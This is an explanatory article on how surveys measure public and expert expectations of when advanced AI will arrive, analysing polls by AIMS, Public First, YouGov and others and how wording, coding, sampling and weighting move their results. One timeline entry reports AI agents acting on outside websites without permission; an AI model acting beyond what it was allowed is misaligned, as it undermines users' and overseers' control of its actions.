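# How Public Expectations of When Advanced AI Will Arrive Change Over Time

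## What surveys of AI arrival dates ask and how answers can move

Surveys of AI arrival dates measure when people expect a specified kind of advanced artificial intelligence to exist. People answer with a calendar year or a number of years from now, which forecasters often call a timeline. Researchers have repeatedly asked AI specialists such questions since 2016. Since 2021, they have also asked the general public more than once in a few surveys.

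If the typical answer is earlier this year than last year, people may have changed their minds, or the pollster may have reached different people, worded the milestone differently or left a group of answers out of the calculation. Any of these differences in the survey can shift the typical date by years.

### Milestones

"Advanced AI" is too vague to put a date on, so survey writers pick specific milestones, which have varied considerably. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that used two. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can do any task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists once machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such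 as sitting on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. A robot surgeon would count if a company could build it, even if no hospital would buy it. Researchers put the two milestones decades apart, although the dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

The same initials can also stand for an easier milestone. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), most respondents saw a definition in which the H stood for "human-level" and machines had to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This definition lets machines fall short on up to a tenth of tasks and drops the requirement that they be cheaper.

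Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). It defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

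*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, which asks how many years away AGI is but did not include AGI among the terms it defined for respondents. One respondent may have had a good chatbot in mind and another a machine that can run a company. The popular meaning of AGI can also change between survey waves, which can move the expected date even if nobody has changed their views about technology.

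AIMS defined its main milestone, sentience, as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". HLMI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) concern what AI can do. A machine might do every job without feeling anything, so the date someone gives for sentient AI is weak evidence of when they expect highly capable AI.

### Answer formats

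In the simplest format, respondents give a number of years. AIMS asked, "how many years from now do you think that robots/AIs will be sentient?" Respondents could enter a number, or answer that AI is already sentient or never will be. They could not answer "not sure", although 38% chose that option on another question in the survey, about whether AI could ever be sentient. Some of the numbers are therefore guesses by people with no view.

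Other pollsters offer date bands, such as "within five years", "five to ten years" and "more than ten years". Bands are easier to answer and leave room for "don't know", but they are less precise. If the middle respondent falls in "five to ten years" in two successive polls, the expected date could have moved by almost five years without the change appearing in the results.

A single date also doesn't show how sure a person is. Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities in two ways. Half of their respondents estimated the chance of reaching a milestone within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half named the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crosses 50% as the group's forecast. That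 year need not match the typical respondent's 50% date. Asking about fixed years also tends to produce later dates than asking about fixed probabilities.

LEAP's AGI question had two parts. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Then they gave the year they would expect this to happen, if it does. Because the second answer is conditional, someone who answers 60% and then names 2050 as the even-odds year is giving AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2050.

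The last format replaces the date with a choice among scenarios. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described three states of AI at the end of 2030 and asked for the probability of each:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate one it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere a human can.
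- In the rapid one it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 forum post about an earlier use of these scenarios in LEAP, objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress and that respondents had no option for stagnation. A LEAP report author replied that respondents pick the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower than the scenario describes. Anchoring is still a worry, because people without firm views may take the three descriptions as the range of reasonable opinion.

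The post also pointed out that LEAP had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 but reported the answers as probabilities. These are different, because someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. The institute reworded its report in December 2025.

### Who answers

In a repeated cross-section, pollsters ask new people the same question each time, whereas in a panel they return to the same people. Anthis and colleagues call AIMS longitudinal, but it is a repeated cross-section because they barred anyone who had taken one wave from the next. This design shows only net change. If a fifth of the public changes its answer from 20 years to five while another fifth changes from five to 20, the distribution of answers stays the same.

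A panel would show both movements. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters across waves nine months apart for one LEAP question on AI's impact. Panels also have problems. People drop out, those who stay may be more interested in the subject, and being asked about AI every few months may prompt them to read about it.

How a pollster recruits people matters at least as much. For a probability sample, researchers pick people at random, for instance from a list of postal addresses. An opt-in sample uses people who signed up, often through an advertisement or a site that pays for answers. AIMS recruited from commercial online opt-in panels, including Ipsos iSay and Dynata. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared answers from three samples of each type in 2021 with 28 known facts about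 US adults. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the probability samples by 2.6.

Much of that error seemed to come from people who answer "yes" to nearly anything. About 8% of adults in the opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. Such people may well choose an option like "AI is already sentient." If 8% of a sample picks it regardless of what they believe, and 12% of the rest sincerely believe it, the poll result will be 19%. If the share of such people stayed steady, they would inflate the result in every wave but distort the trend less.

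Pollsters correct for a lopsided sample by weighting. If women are 60% of the sample and 51% of the population, each woman's answer counts as 0.85 of an answer. AIMS used raking, which adjusts the weights to match the census on one trait after another until all of them fit. Weighting can only correct for traits that the pollster has measured and included. If people who join online panels are keener on technology than others of the same age and schooling, the weighted result will still overstate the public's enthusiasm for technology. According to a brief by OPRE (2024), a research office in the US health department, weighting methods for opt-in samples in general need strong assumptions to remove selection bias.

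Most surveys report a median, the answer of the person in the middle. If five people answer 2, 5, 5, 10 and 1,000 years, the median is 5, while the mean is about 204, which isn't close to any of the answers. A median can also include people who answer "never", by ranking them after everyone who gives a date, whereas a mean needs a number for every answer. But because people favor round numbers, the median can hide a gradual change and then jump. If most answers are either 5 or 10 years, the median stays at 5 while the share saying five years or less falls from 65% to 51%, then jumps to 10 when two more people in a hundred change their answer.

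### "Five years from now", twice

The expected arrival date is the survey year plus the answer, so the date can move even when the answer stays the same. If the median answer is "five years from now" in both 2021 and 2023, the expected date has moved from 2026 to 2028. For the date to stay at 2026, the answer would have had to drop to three years. The shift is easy to miss when a chart shows only the answers. Grace and colleagues' fixed-years format has the same problem, since "within 10 years" also ends later each time the question is asked.

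People seem to answer partly in years from now rather than in calendar dates. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander discusses Platt's Law, which says that forecasts of transformative AI always land about 30 years after the day they are made. He compared the dates that AI researchers gave for 32 milestones in 2016 with those they gave in 2022. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the zero expected if researchers had kept the same dates and the six expected if they had kept the same number of years from now. (The mean shift was about one year, because three milestones had moved 14 to 29 years earlier.) Alexander suspects that people use a figure like 30 years to mean "hard but not impossible", whatever year they are asked. If so, a constant answer may reflect a habit of speech more than a postponed forecast.

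### "Already" and "never"

Imagine eleven people who answer: already, already, already, already, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, never, never. Their median depends on whom the analyst keeps.

| Answers in the calculation | People left | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All, with "already" as zero and "never" last | 11 | 5 years |
| All but "never" | 9 | 2 years |
| All but "already" | 7 | 20 years |
| Numbers only | 5 | 10 years |

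The choice can even reverse the direction of a trend. If the person who said 50 years switches to "never" and everyone else's answer stays the same, the median of the numeric answers drops from 10 years to 7.5. The group then appears to expect AI sooner because one member now expects it never to arrive. If instead the person who said 2 years switches to "already", the median rises from 10 years to 15.

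Anthis and colleagues use more than one rule for handling "already" and "never" answers. In their box plot, "already" counts as the shortest answer and "never" as the longest. In the text, they describe the sentience median as that of people who expect sentient AI in the future, but in a caption they describe it as leaving out only those who said "never". Anyone comparing such a median with another survey's needs to know which rule produced it.

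### Sampling error of a difference

Now suppose 55% of 1,000 people expect human-level AI by 2040, and a year later 56% of a new 1,000 do. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3.1 points at the usual 95% level, meaning that if the pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 3.1 points of the true figure. The margin on the change is larger, because both polls contribute error. If a share $p$ of $n$ people give an answer, that poll's margin is $m=1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which comes to 0.0308 in each of these two polls. The margins of separate polls combine like the short sides of a right triangle:

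$$\sqrt{m_1^2+m_2^2}=\sqrt{0.0308^2+0.0308^2}\approx0.044$$

The observed rise is 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 5.4. For a one-point change to be statistically significant, the pollster would need at least 19,000 people in each poll.

Weighting widens the margin further. In an example from Langer Research's online calculator, *MOE*, weighting makes 1,000 interviews only as precise as 667 unweighted ones. With weights like that in both polls, the 4.4-point margin becomes 5.3. A panel has a smaller margin because it interviews the same people both times, so chance differences between two samples don't affect the change. If 30 of the same 1,000 people switch to yes and 20 switch to no, the net rise is again one point, with a margin of about 1.4.

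More polls help too. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* advises that two polls are almost always too few to measure a change, but a gradual shift across many polls can be evidence of a trend even when each change between polls is within the margin of error.

All this arithmetic assumes random sampling. The American pollsters' professional association, AAPOR, restricts the margin of error to probability samples in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates* (2018) explains that any such figure for an opt-in sample rests on a model of what other samples would have looked like. The margin of about 3 points that Anthis and colleagues quote for AIMS is best read as a minimum.

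### Events between the waves

When an answer changes by more than chance would explain, people look for a cause in the news. Often several possible causes fall between the same two rounds of a survey. Anthis and colleagues ran the main AIMS survey in November and December 2021 and again in April and May 2023, and the first three entries below all fall between those rounds.

- **June 2022:** Google engineer Blake Lemoine argues that the company's chatbot LaMDA is sentient, and later loses his job.
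- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause on advanced AI development.
- **June to October 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic disclose cases in which their AI agents acted on outside websites without permission.
- **July to November 2026:** More than 1,100 AI company employees ask the US government to back tools for pacing automated AI development, and the heads of several leading AI companies call for a slowdown.

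## Repeated polls that ask the public for a date

Two organizations have asked the general public more than once when advanced AI will arrive. The Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit research organization, asks Americans in its AIMS survey when AI will be sentient. Public First, a British polling company, asks when an AI will be as smart as a human. The AIMS median fell from ten years to five between 2021 and 2023, while Public First's US figure barely changed between 2023 and 2024.

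### AIMS: ten years, then five

The first wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* covered 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022). The second covered 1,169 new people in April and May 2023 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023). The question about how many years away sentient AI is began with the words "If you had to guess".

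The 2023 report gives the medians as ten years in 2021 and five in 2023. In both waves the researchers counted "already" as zero and left out people who answered "never". An earlier version of *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the 2023 answers: 20.0% said AI was already sentient, 10.0% said it never would be, and the other 70% gave a number. The median of the numbers alone was ten years, and including the "already" answers as zeros lowers it to five. If "never" were ranked last instead of left out, the median would fall between five and ten years.

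The ten-year answer in late 2021 meant an expected date of late 2031, and the five-year answer in spring 2023 meant spring 2028, so the expected date moved about three and a half years earlier. If people had still expected late 2031, their 2023 answer would have been between eight and nine years. Pauketat and colleagues write that expectations shortened by three years, which is puzzling given the fall from ten years to five but matches the gap between 2031 and 2028.

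They also write that the change was not statistically significant. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, however, reports significant changes in the share answering "already", the share answering "never" and the median estimate of those expecting sentience in the future, all with p-values below 0.001 (chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tries). Correcting for the survey's many comparisons probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, since results that strong would normally survive the correction. Outliers might, since a few answers of thousands of years can distort a test based on averages but hardly affect one based on ranks.

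### The switched codes

In 2021, people answering this question typed 0 for "never" and -1 for "already". The 2023 survey swapped the two codes, which Pauketat and colleagues call a minor wording change.

In 2021, an answer of 0 counted as "never". But someone who thought AI was already sentient could easily have typed 0, since zero years from now means now. So could someone who just wanted to get past the question. In 2023, both would have counted as "already", so the "already" share would rise, the "never" share would fall, and the median would get shorter without anyone changing their mind.

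The 2023 figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose the researchers had kept the old codes and all of the 20% who said "already" had typed 0 by mistake. The analysis would have dropped them as "never" answers, leaving the 70% who gave a number, whose median is ten years, the same as in 2021. This is an upper limit on the effect, because surely some people followed the instructions in 2021, but even a partial mix-up might be enough to make the median fall from ten to five years. The data are public, so anyone can check how many people in 2021 said elsewhere in the survey that sentient AI exists and then typed 0 here.

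One result suggests that the mix-up isn't the whole story. The median of people who gave a number leaves out both codes, so switching them can't affect it directly, and this is one of the figures that changed significantly in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*

### What the other sentience questions show

AIMS also has sentience questions without number codes, which are a useful check. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) ran a third wave with 1,099 adults in November and December 2024, and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* reports its figures for these questions.

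| Answer | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some existing AI is sentient | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| AI could be sentient someday | 35% | 38% | 35% |
| AI could never be sentient | 24% | 24% | 25% |

Sampling error could explain each of these differences. But on the date question, the shares answering "already" and "never" both changed significantly between 2021 and 2023. If the share of people who believe AI is sentient had really changed, the first row should show a change too. The switched codes are a better explanation for at least that part of the result.

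Answers to a fourth question did change. On average, people put the chance that AI would be sentient within the next 100 years at 60% in 2021 and 64% in 2023, and both publications treat the rise as significant. The 100-year period in the 2023 question ends about 17 months later, but that difference hardly matters over a century. So there is decent evidence that Americans became a little more confident that sentient AI will arrive within a century, and weaker evidence that they came to expect it several years sooner.

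The dates in the same table may not all reflect what respondents believed. In 2023, 24% said AI could never be sentient, but only 10% answered "never" when asked how many years it would take. At least 14% of respondents therefore gave a date for something they considered impossible, or said it had already happened. Only the yes-or-no question had a "not sure" option, but that can't explain the answers of people who had already said a definite no. They may have read "if you had to guess" as a request for an estimate regardless of what they believed. Pauketat and colleagues similarly found in the first wave that people seemed more uncertain when choosing between yes, no and not sure than when giving a number.

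### AGI in two years, superintelligence in five

The AIMS team also ran a supplementary survey of 1,099 adults, which Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, date to May–July 2023. It used the same "how many years from now" format for three more milestones. Leaving out people who said "never", the medians were:

- two years for AGI, or mid-2025
- five years for human-level AI, or mid-2028
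- five years for superintelligence, also mid-2028

The gap between the estimates for AGI and human-level AI probably reflects the wording more than the technology, since many specialists use the two terms to mean much the same thing. It is also odd that human-level AI and superintelligence share an estimate of five years. Either people expect AI to go from matching humans to far surpassing them almost at once, or they answer "five years" for anything that sounds advanced and not too far off. The second explanation seems likelier, because the main survey's median for sentience was also five years, and sentience is a different kind of milestone.

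These medians also come from a questionnaire that focused more on the dangers of AI than the main survey did. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 61.5% in the main 2023 survey and 69.5% in the supplement a few weeks later. The margin of error on the difference is about four points, so the eight-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* suggests the accompanying questions as one possible reason. If they can shift support for a ban by several points, they can presumably shift guesses about dates too.

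A single survey can't show a trend, and the published results include little about later waves. In their report on the 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues summarize the series by saying that the public expects sentient AI, human-like AI, general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years. That range matches the 2023 medians, so it shouldn't count as a new measurement. If the medians were still two and five years in late 2024, the expected dates had moved later by about a year and a half, to late 2026 for AGI and late 2029 for the rest.

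*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Sentience Institute ran another wave and another supplement in 2025, but gives no arrival dates from either. The AGI answers will be interesting to compare with those from 2023, when at least half of the respondents who didn't say "never" thought AGI already existed or would by mid-2025. Anyone who thought so then must now either say that AGI exists or give a later date.

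### Public First: 56%, then 55%

Public First asked when an AI "as smart as a human", "either a computer program or a robot", was likely to be first developed. Respondents chose a period instead of typing a number. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports an online poll of 2,003 UK adults on 8–14 March 2023. The median UK answer was 2030–2039, and 21% said such an AI already existed. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023), under the same title, polled 2,052 US adults on 8–19 March.

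*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, May 2024) repeated the question in the US. It found that 55% expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% the year before, and that 28% said it already existed.

Many of the 28% who answered "already" may have had a fairly easy test in mind. When Public First asked Americans in 2023 what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, the most common answer was to hold a conversation with one (47%), which ChatGPT could already do. Being creative (43%) and discovering a new scientific idea (40%) came next. Asked which animal came closest to today's most advanced AI in intelligence, 29% chose a human adult, more than chose any other animal on the list.

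The date stayed stable even though the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT several times rose from 20% to 35% that year, and the share who said AI was developing faster than they expected rose from 42% to 51%. People could be surprised by the pace of AI and still give the same date, perhaps because "the 2030s" already seemed soon.

### Does "2023–2029" fit?

The 2023 US report gives two different sets of results for the same question. According to its summary, respondents on average expected human-level AI between 2023 and 2029, and 28% thought it had already arrived. Later in the report, the median is 2030–2039, and the share who thought it had already arrived is 21%.

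The later passage is probably a mistake. Its two figures match those in the UK report and appear in the same sentences, so the writers most likely reused the UK text and forgot to update it. The correct "already" figure for the US in 2023 would then be 28%, the same as in 2024. If 21% were correct, the "already" share would have risen by seven points in a year.

The average of 2023–2029 still has to fit with the 56% who expected human-level AI by the end of 2039. Whether it does depends on how Public First treated people who said "never" or "don't know". If the median covers everyone, at least 50% must have answered "already" or 2023–2029, which would leave a strangely small share, no more than 6%, for the whole of the 2030s. If Public First left out the people who gave no date, the two figures fit together much better. The right-hand column of the table assumes that these people were 20%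 of the sample. This is a guess, though 12% did say in answer to another question that an AI could never be as smart as a human.

| Share of all US respondents, 2023 | Median of everyone | Median of the 80% who gave a date |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by 2029 | 50% | 40% |
| Already | 28% | 28% |
| 2023–2029, at least | 22% | 12% |
| 2030–2039, at most | 6% | 16% |

The summary can be right only for people who had a date in mind. For the public as a whole, it is safer to place the middle answer in the 2030s. The 56% figure is better for comparisons over time because Dupont and colleagues report it alongside the 2024 result.

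### Counting the year that passed

Public First's figure is easier to compare across years than an AIMS median, because "by the end of the 2030s" refers to the same date whenever the poll takes place. The share of people who expect advanced AI by then stays the same if their expected dates don't change, and falls if those dates move later.

These polls, taken a year apart, can't distinguish a public that kept its date from one that pushed it back by a year. If 28% answered "already" in 2023, another 28% must have chosen a period between 2023 and 2039, or about 1.6 percentage points a year if spread evenly over those 17 years. If everyone had pushed their date back by a year, the combined 56% would have fallen to roughly 54%, and it actually fell to 55%. With about 2,000 people in each poll, the margin of error on the change is around three points, and more after allowing for weighting and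 an online sample. Public First's finding of "remarkable consistency" fairly describes the answers, but two polls four or five years apart could show whether the public is pushing its date back.

The 2039 cutoff also hides changes that don't cross it. A person who said 2035–2039 in one poll and 2025–2029 in the next would count as "by the end of the 2030s" both times, so expected dates could have moved noticeably earlier without changing the headline share. If 28% is right for both years, the steady "already" figure rules out a large increase in people who think human-level AI has arrived, but not a shift from the 2030s to the late 2020s.

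The two series don't necessarily contradict each other. AIMS compares late 2021, before ChatGPT, with spring 2023, while Public First started only after ChatGPT came out. Expected dates may have moved earlier between 2021 and early 2023 and then stayed roughly stable. Or they may have hardly moved in either period, with most of the AIMS drop coming from the switched codes. Some shortening before spring 2023 seems more likely than not, but probably less than the three-and-a-half-year drop in the AIMS medians.

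### Different people each time

Both series are repeated cross-sections, so it is hard to know whether people changed or the sample did. In the first AIMS wave, how much people read and watched about AI predicted their answers to seven of the nine questions about its future. In the second, Pauketat and colleagues found that this exposure had risen significantly. The obvious explanation is that people saw more AI news after ChatGPT, but the survey companies may also have recruited more people who were interested in AI, for instance because the subject's popularity made them more willing to take part. The weights wouldn't correct for this, because they didn't cover interest in AI.

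The survey weights also changed between the waves. The researchers weighted the 2021 sample to a population in which 45% of adults were 55 or older, and the 2023 sample to one in which 39% were. This difference comes from the census estimates they used, as the US population did not get that much younger in 17 months. Age is strongly related to the answers. In 2023, 26% of the youngest adults said that some existing AI was sentient, compared with 11% of those 55 and over. Reweighting the 2023 answers to the older age mix would lower the overall figure by a little less than one percentage point, which is small but larger than the whole change on that question between 2021 and 2023.

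Stable results are no easier to interpret, because opposite changes of mind can cancel out. Between Public First's two US polls, some people may have tried ChatGPT and decided it was as smart as a human, while about as many others may have decided it wasn't after using it for a few months and seeing its mistakes.

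## Repeated polls that ask whether AI will surpass people and how fast it is moving

Most pollsters who repeatedly survey the public about AI never ask when advanced AI will arrive. They ask whether people believe AI will overtake humans, whether its progress has surprised them, or whether they disapprove of its pace. The answers to these questions have moved separately, and sometimes in opposite directions, so a rise in any one of them is not reliable evidence that the public expects advanced AI sooner.

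### Will AI "eventually" become more intelligent than people?

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans at least four times how likely they think it is that AI will "eventually become more intelligent than people". In *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will* (2023), 20,810 US adults answered the question on 3 April 2023. YouGov repeated it in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with 1,073 adult citizens on 14–18 March; in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with 1,132 on 5–7 March; and in *AI* (2026), with 1,099 between 31 March and 2 April. All three repeats drew on YouGov's opt-in panel.

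| Answer | April 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It already is | 6% | 14% | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 27% | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 30% | 22% | 22% | 24% |
| Not very likely | 14% | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| Not likely at all | 9% | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| Not sure | 15% | 18% | 17% | 19% |

The table's 2023 column assumes that YouGov listed "very likely" first and "It already is" second to last. YouGov lists that poll's results as 27%, 30%, 14%, 9%, 6% and 15%, while its later lists start with "It already is". If the 2023 results were in the later order, 27% would have thought AI was already more intelligent than people, and that share would have halved within a year, which seems unlikely.

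If so, the "already" share more than doubled in the first year, the only change in the series that looks like a shorter timeline. Some of that increase may come from changes to the survey. YouGov would have moved "It already is" from near the end of the list to the top, where people filling in a form are more likely to pick it. The 2023 poll also had only three questions, with this one first, while the later surveys had dozens, according to YouGov.

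Since then, belief has if anything weakened. The combined share answering "already", "very likely" or "somewhat likely" was 58% in 2024, 60% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. The six-point fall in the last year is barely larger than the margin of error on the difference (about 5.5 points). The rise in "not likely at all" from 9% to 14% is less likely to be due to chance, since the margin of error on that change is about 3.5 points.

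These answers don't show when people expect AI to surpass humans, because "eventually" could mean 2028 or 2300. Someone who used to expect superhuman AI in 2060 and now expects it in 2030 can answer "very likely" both times. Only "It already is" refers to a particular time. The share of respondents who chose that answer didn't grow between 2024 and 2026, even though the share using AI tools at least weekly rose from 22% to 37%.

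The answer scale also matters. In April 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to "ultimately" become more intelligent than people, and estimated that 67% thought it at least moderately likely and 15% not at all likely. Both figures are higher than YouGov's from the same month (57% for "very" or "somewhat" likely, 9% for "not likely at all"), so the results can't differ only because one sample thought AI more likely to surpass people.

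### Robots, twice a year

YouGov also runs a longer series, *Robot intelligence*. Twice a year, it asks Americans whether they most agree that "most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans", that robots will be able to do so in the future, or that they never will. Respondents can also choose "none of these" or "don't know". Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026) covers eleven waves from January 2021 to December 2025, each with 1,001 to 1,085 adults.

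This tracker is useful mainly because four of its waves came before the release of ChatGPT, giving it a baseline that few AI polls have. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) lists it among the few sources that allow comparisons over several years.

The question about robots measures expected dates even less precisely than the question about AI. The future option has no deadline, so someone whose expected date moves from 2100 to 2030 gives the same answer. Someone convinced that the best chatbots outthink people could also still reject the "already" option, since most robots are things like factory arms and vacuum cleaners.

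In the British version of the tracker, few people seem to choose the "already" option. YouGov's *How intelligent Brits think robots are* surveys about 2,000 adults per wave. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are*, a news item from October 2023, reported that 50% thought robots would be able to surpass humans in the future, 19% took the opposite view and 18% didn't know, which leaves at most 13% for "already".

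### What AI will do better "a decade from now"

YouGov comes closest to asking for a date with a question about how capable AI will be at various tasks in ten years, "compared to people who do these things professionally". It asked 2,000 adult citizens on 1–5 June in *Views on AI* (2023), 1,122 people on 8–11 August in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and a third sample in the spring 2026 survey. Nineteen tasks appear in all three surveys. The table shows the share of respondents who expected AI to be somewhat or much better than professionals at some of these tasks.

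| Task | June 2023 | August 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 55% | 57% | 45% |
| Creating software | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Conducting scientific research | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 23% | 22% |
| Providing customer service | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Running a business | 21% | 17% | 14% |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 30% | 29% | 25% |

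For all 19 tasks, a smaller share of Americans in 2026 than in 2023 expected AI to outperform professionals "a decade from now." That phrase meant 2033 in the first survey and 2036 in the last. If people had kept the same expected dates, the shares should have risen, because AI had nearly three more years to improve. Taken at face value, the declines mean that Americans have pushed those dates back.

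The order of the questions could explain much of the most recent drop. In August 2025, the question about the next decade comes before a question about AI's abilities today, and in 2026 it comes after. If respondents saw the questions in that order, those in 2026 had just rated today's AI and may have largely repeated their answers. In August 2025, 42% said AI was already better than professional translators and 57% said it would be in a decade. In 2026, the figures were 47% and 45%. Across the ten tasks that appeared in both questions in both YouGov polls, the average gap between the future and present figures shrank from about ten points to four.

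This can't explain the period from June 2023 to August 2025, when nobody had rated today's AI first. The average fell by only a point in that period, but the deadline was two years later, so even a flat average would suggest that expected dates moved back a little. Some people may also have picked the lowest rating, "much worse" than professionals, because they dislike AI. The share who picked it averaged 16% in 2023, 19% in 2025 and 22% in 2026, and it's hard to see what happened in AI during those years that would have lowered expectations of its future abilities so much.

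### Does AI already think better than people?

In 2026 YouGov began asking how AI's thinking compares with people's now. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, 43% rated AI's thinking and reasoning as worse than humans', 21% as about the same and 17% as better. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026) gives the sample as 1,604 adult citizens. On 16–20 July, YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens whether AI could think better or worse than the average person, and 29% said worse, 25% the same and 33% better.

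The "better" share nearly doubled in seven weeks, most likely because the comparison changed. "Humans" may bring to mind people at their best, while "the average person" is a lower standard. In the July poll, "better" led "worse" by 45 points when AI was compared with a toddler, but by one point when it was compared with a college professor. Answers also depended on the kind of thinking. More people rated AI better than worse on factual questions (44% to 18%) and, narrowly, on complex reasoning (33% to 28%), but fewer did on creativity (25% to 37%).

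Some answers reflected opinions of the people being compared with AI. Fifty-two percent of respondents said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden. Democrats and Republicans were both much more likely to rate AI above members of the other party than above members of their own.

Opinions about whether AI has already surpassed people affect polls that ask for a date, because anyone who thinks AI has reached the milestone will answer "already". Within four months, YouGov found 10% saying AI was already more intelligent than people, 17% saying it reasoned better than humans and 33% saying it thought better than the average person. A pollster could therefore triple the number of "already" answers by changing the comparison in the question, which would also shift the median date.

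### Changing life "a lot" in the next few years

Fox News has asked voters how much AI will change the way we live in the next few years. The share answering "a lot" rose from 43% in 2023 to 53% in a poll of 28 February to 2 March 2026. In the 2026 poll, another 34% said "some", 8% "not much" and 4% "not at all". Its 1,004 registered voters were drawn at random from a national voter file, so its three-point margin of error is more meaningful than one from an opt-in panel. If the 2023 poll was about the same size, the ten-point rise is well beyond what sampling error would produce.

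Part of the rise could have happened without anyone changing their forecast, because "the next few years" meant until about 2026 in the first poll and until about 2029 in the second.

The question also doesn't specify a level of capability. A voter who believes human-level AI is a century away might still expect "a lot" of change because employers will use today's chatbots to cut staff, or because fake videos will make the news impossible to trust. Voters may have had effects like these in mind, since 80% in the same poll were extremely or very concerned that AI is eroding trust in what they see and hear in the news and on social media. The Fox News series is decent evidence that Americans expect more upheaval soon, but only weak evidence about when they expect AI to match people.

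### "Faster than I expected"

In Public First's US polls, the share saying that AI was developing faster than they expected rose by nine points between 2023 and 2024, but the share expecting human-level AI by the end of the 2030s stayed at about 55%. This is surprising, because people who find AI further along than they expected should probably bring their forecasts forward. The share expecting human-level AI by then also held steady in Britain, at 49% and then 47%, according to the UK report published by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank.

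Most of the additional 9% of Americans who were surprised clearly did not move their forecast for human-level AI from after 2039 to before it. If they all had, the share expecting it before 2039 would have risen to about 65%, an increase far outside the margin of error of about three points.

One reason may be that the question doesn't specify a starting point. Someone astonished by ChatGPT in December 2022 could have revised their predicted date by the first poll in March 2023. In 2024, they could still truthfully say that AI was developing faster than they had expected, even if they hadn't revised their date again.

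People can also be surprised by how widely AI has spread rather than by progress toward human-level AI. Dupont and colleagues found that awareness of ChatGPT nearly doubled between the two polls. For someone who had never heard of chatbots and now finds them at work and on their phone, AI has certainly moved fast. And many people probably never had an expectation about AI's pace, so if they say it is moving faster than they expected, they may just mean that it seems fast.

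### "Too fast"

In October 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The figures were similar before the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September. In YouGov polls, 71% said "too fast" on 9–11 May, and 65% said "too quickly" on a similar question at the end of that month.

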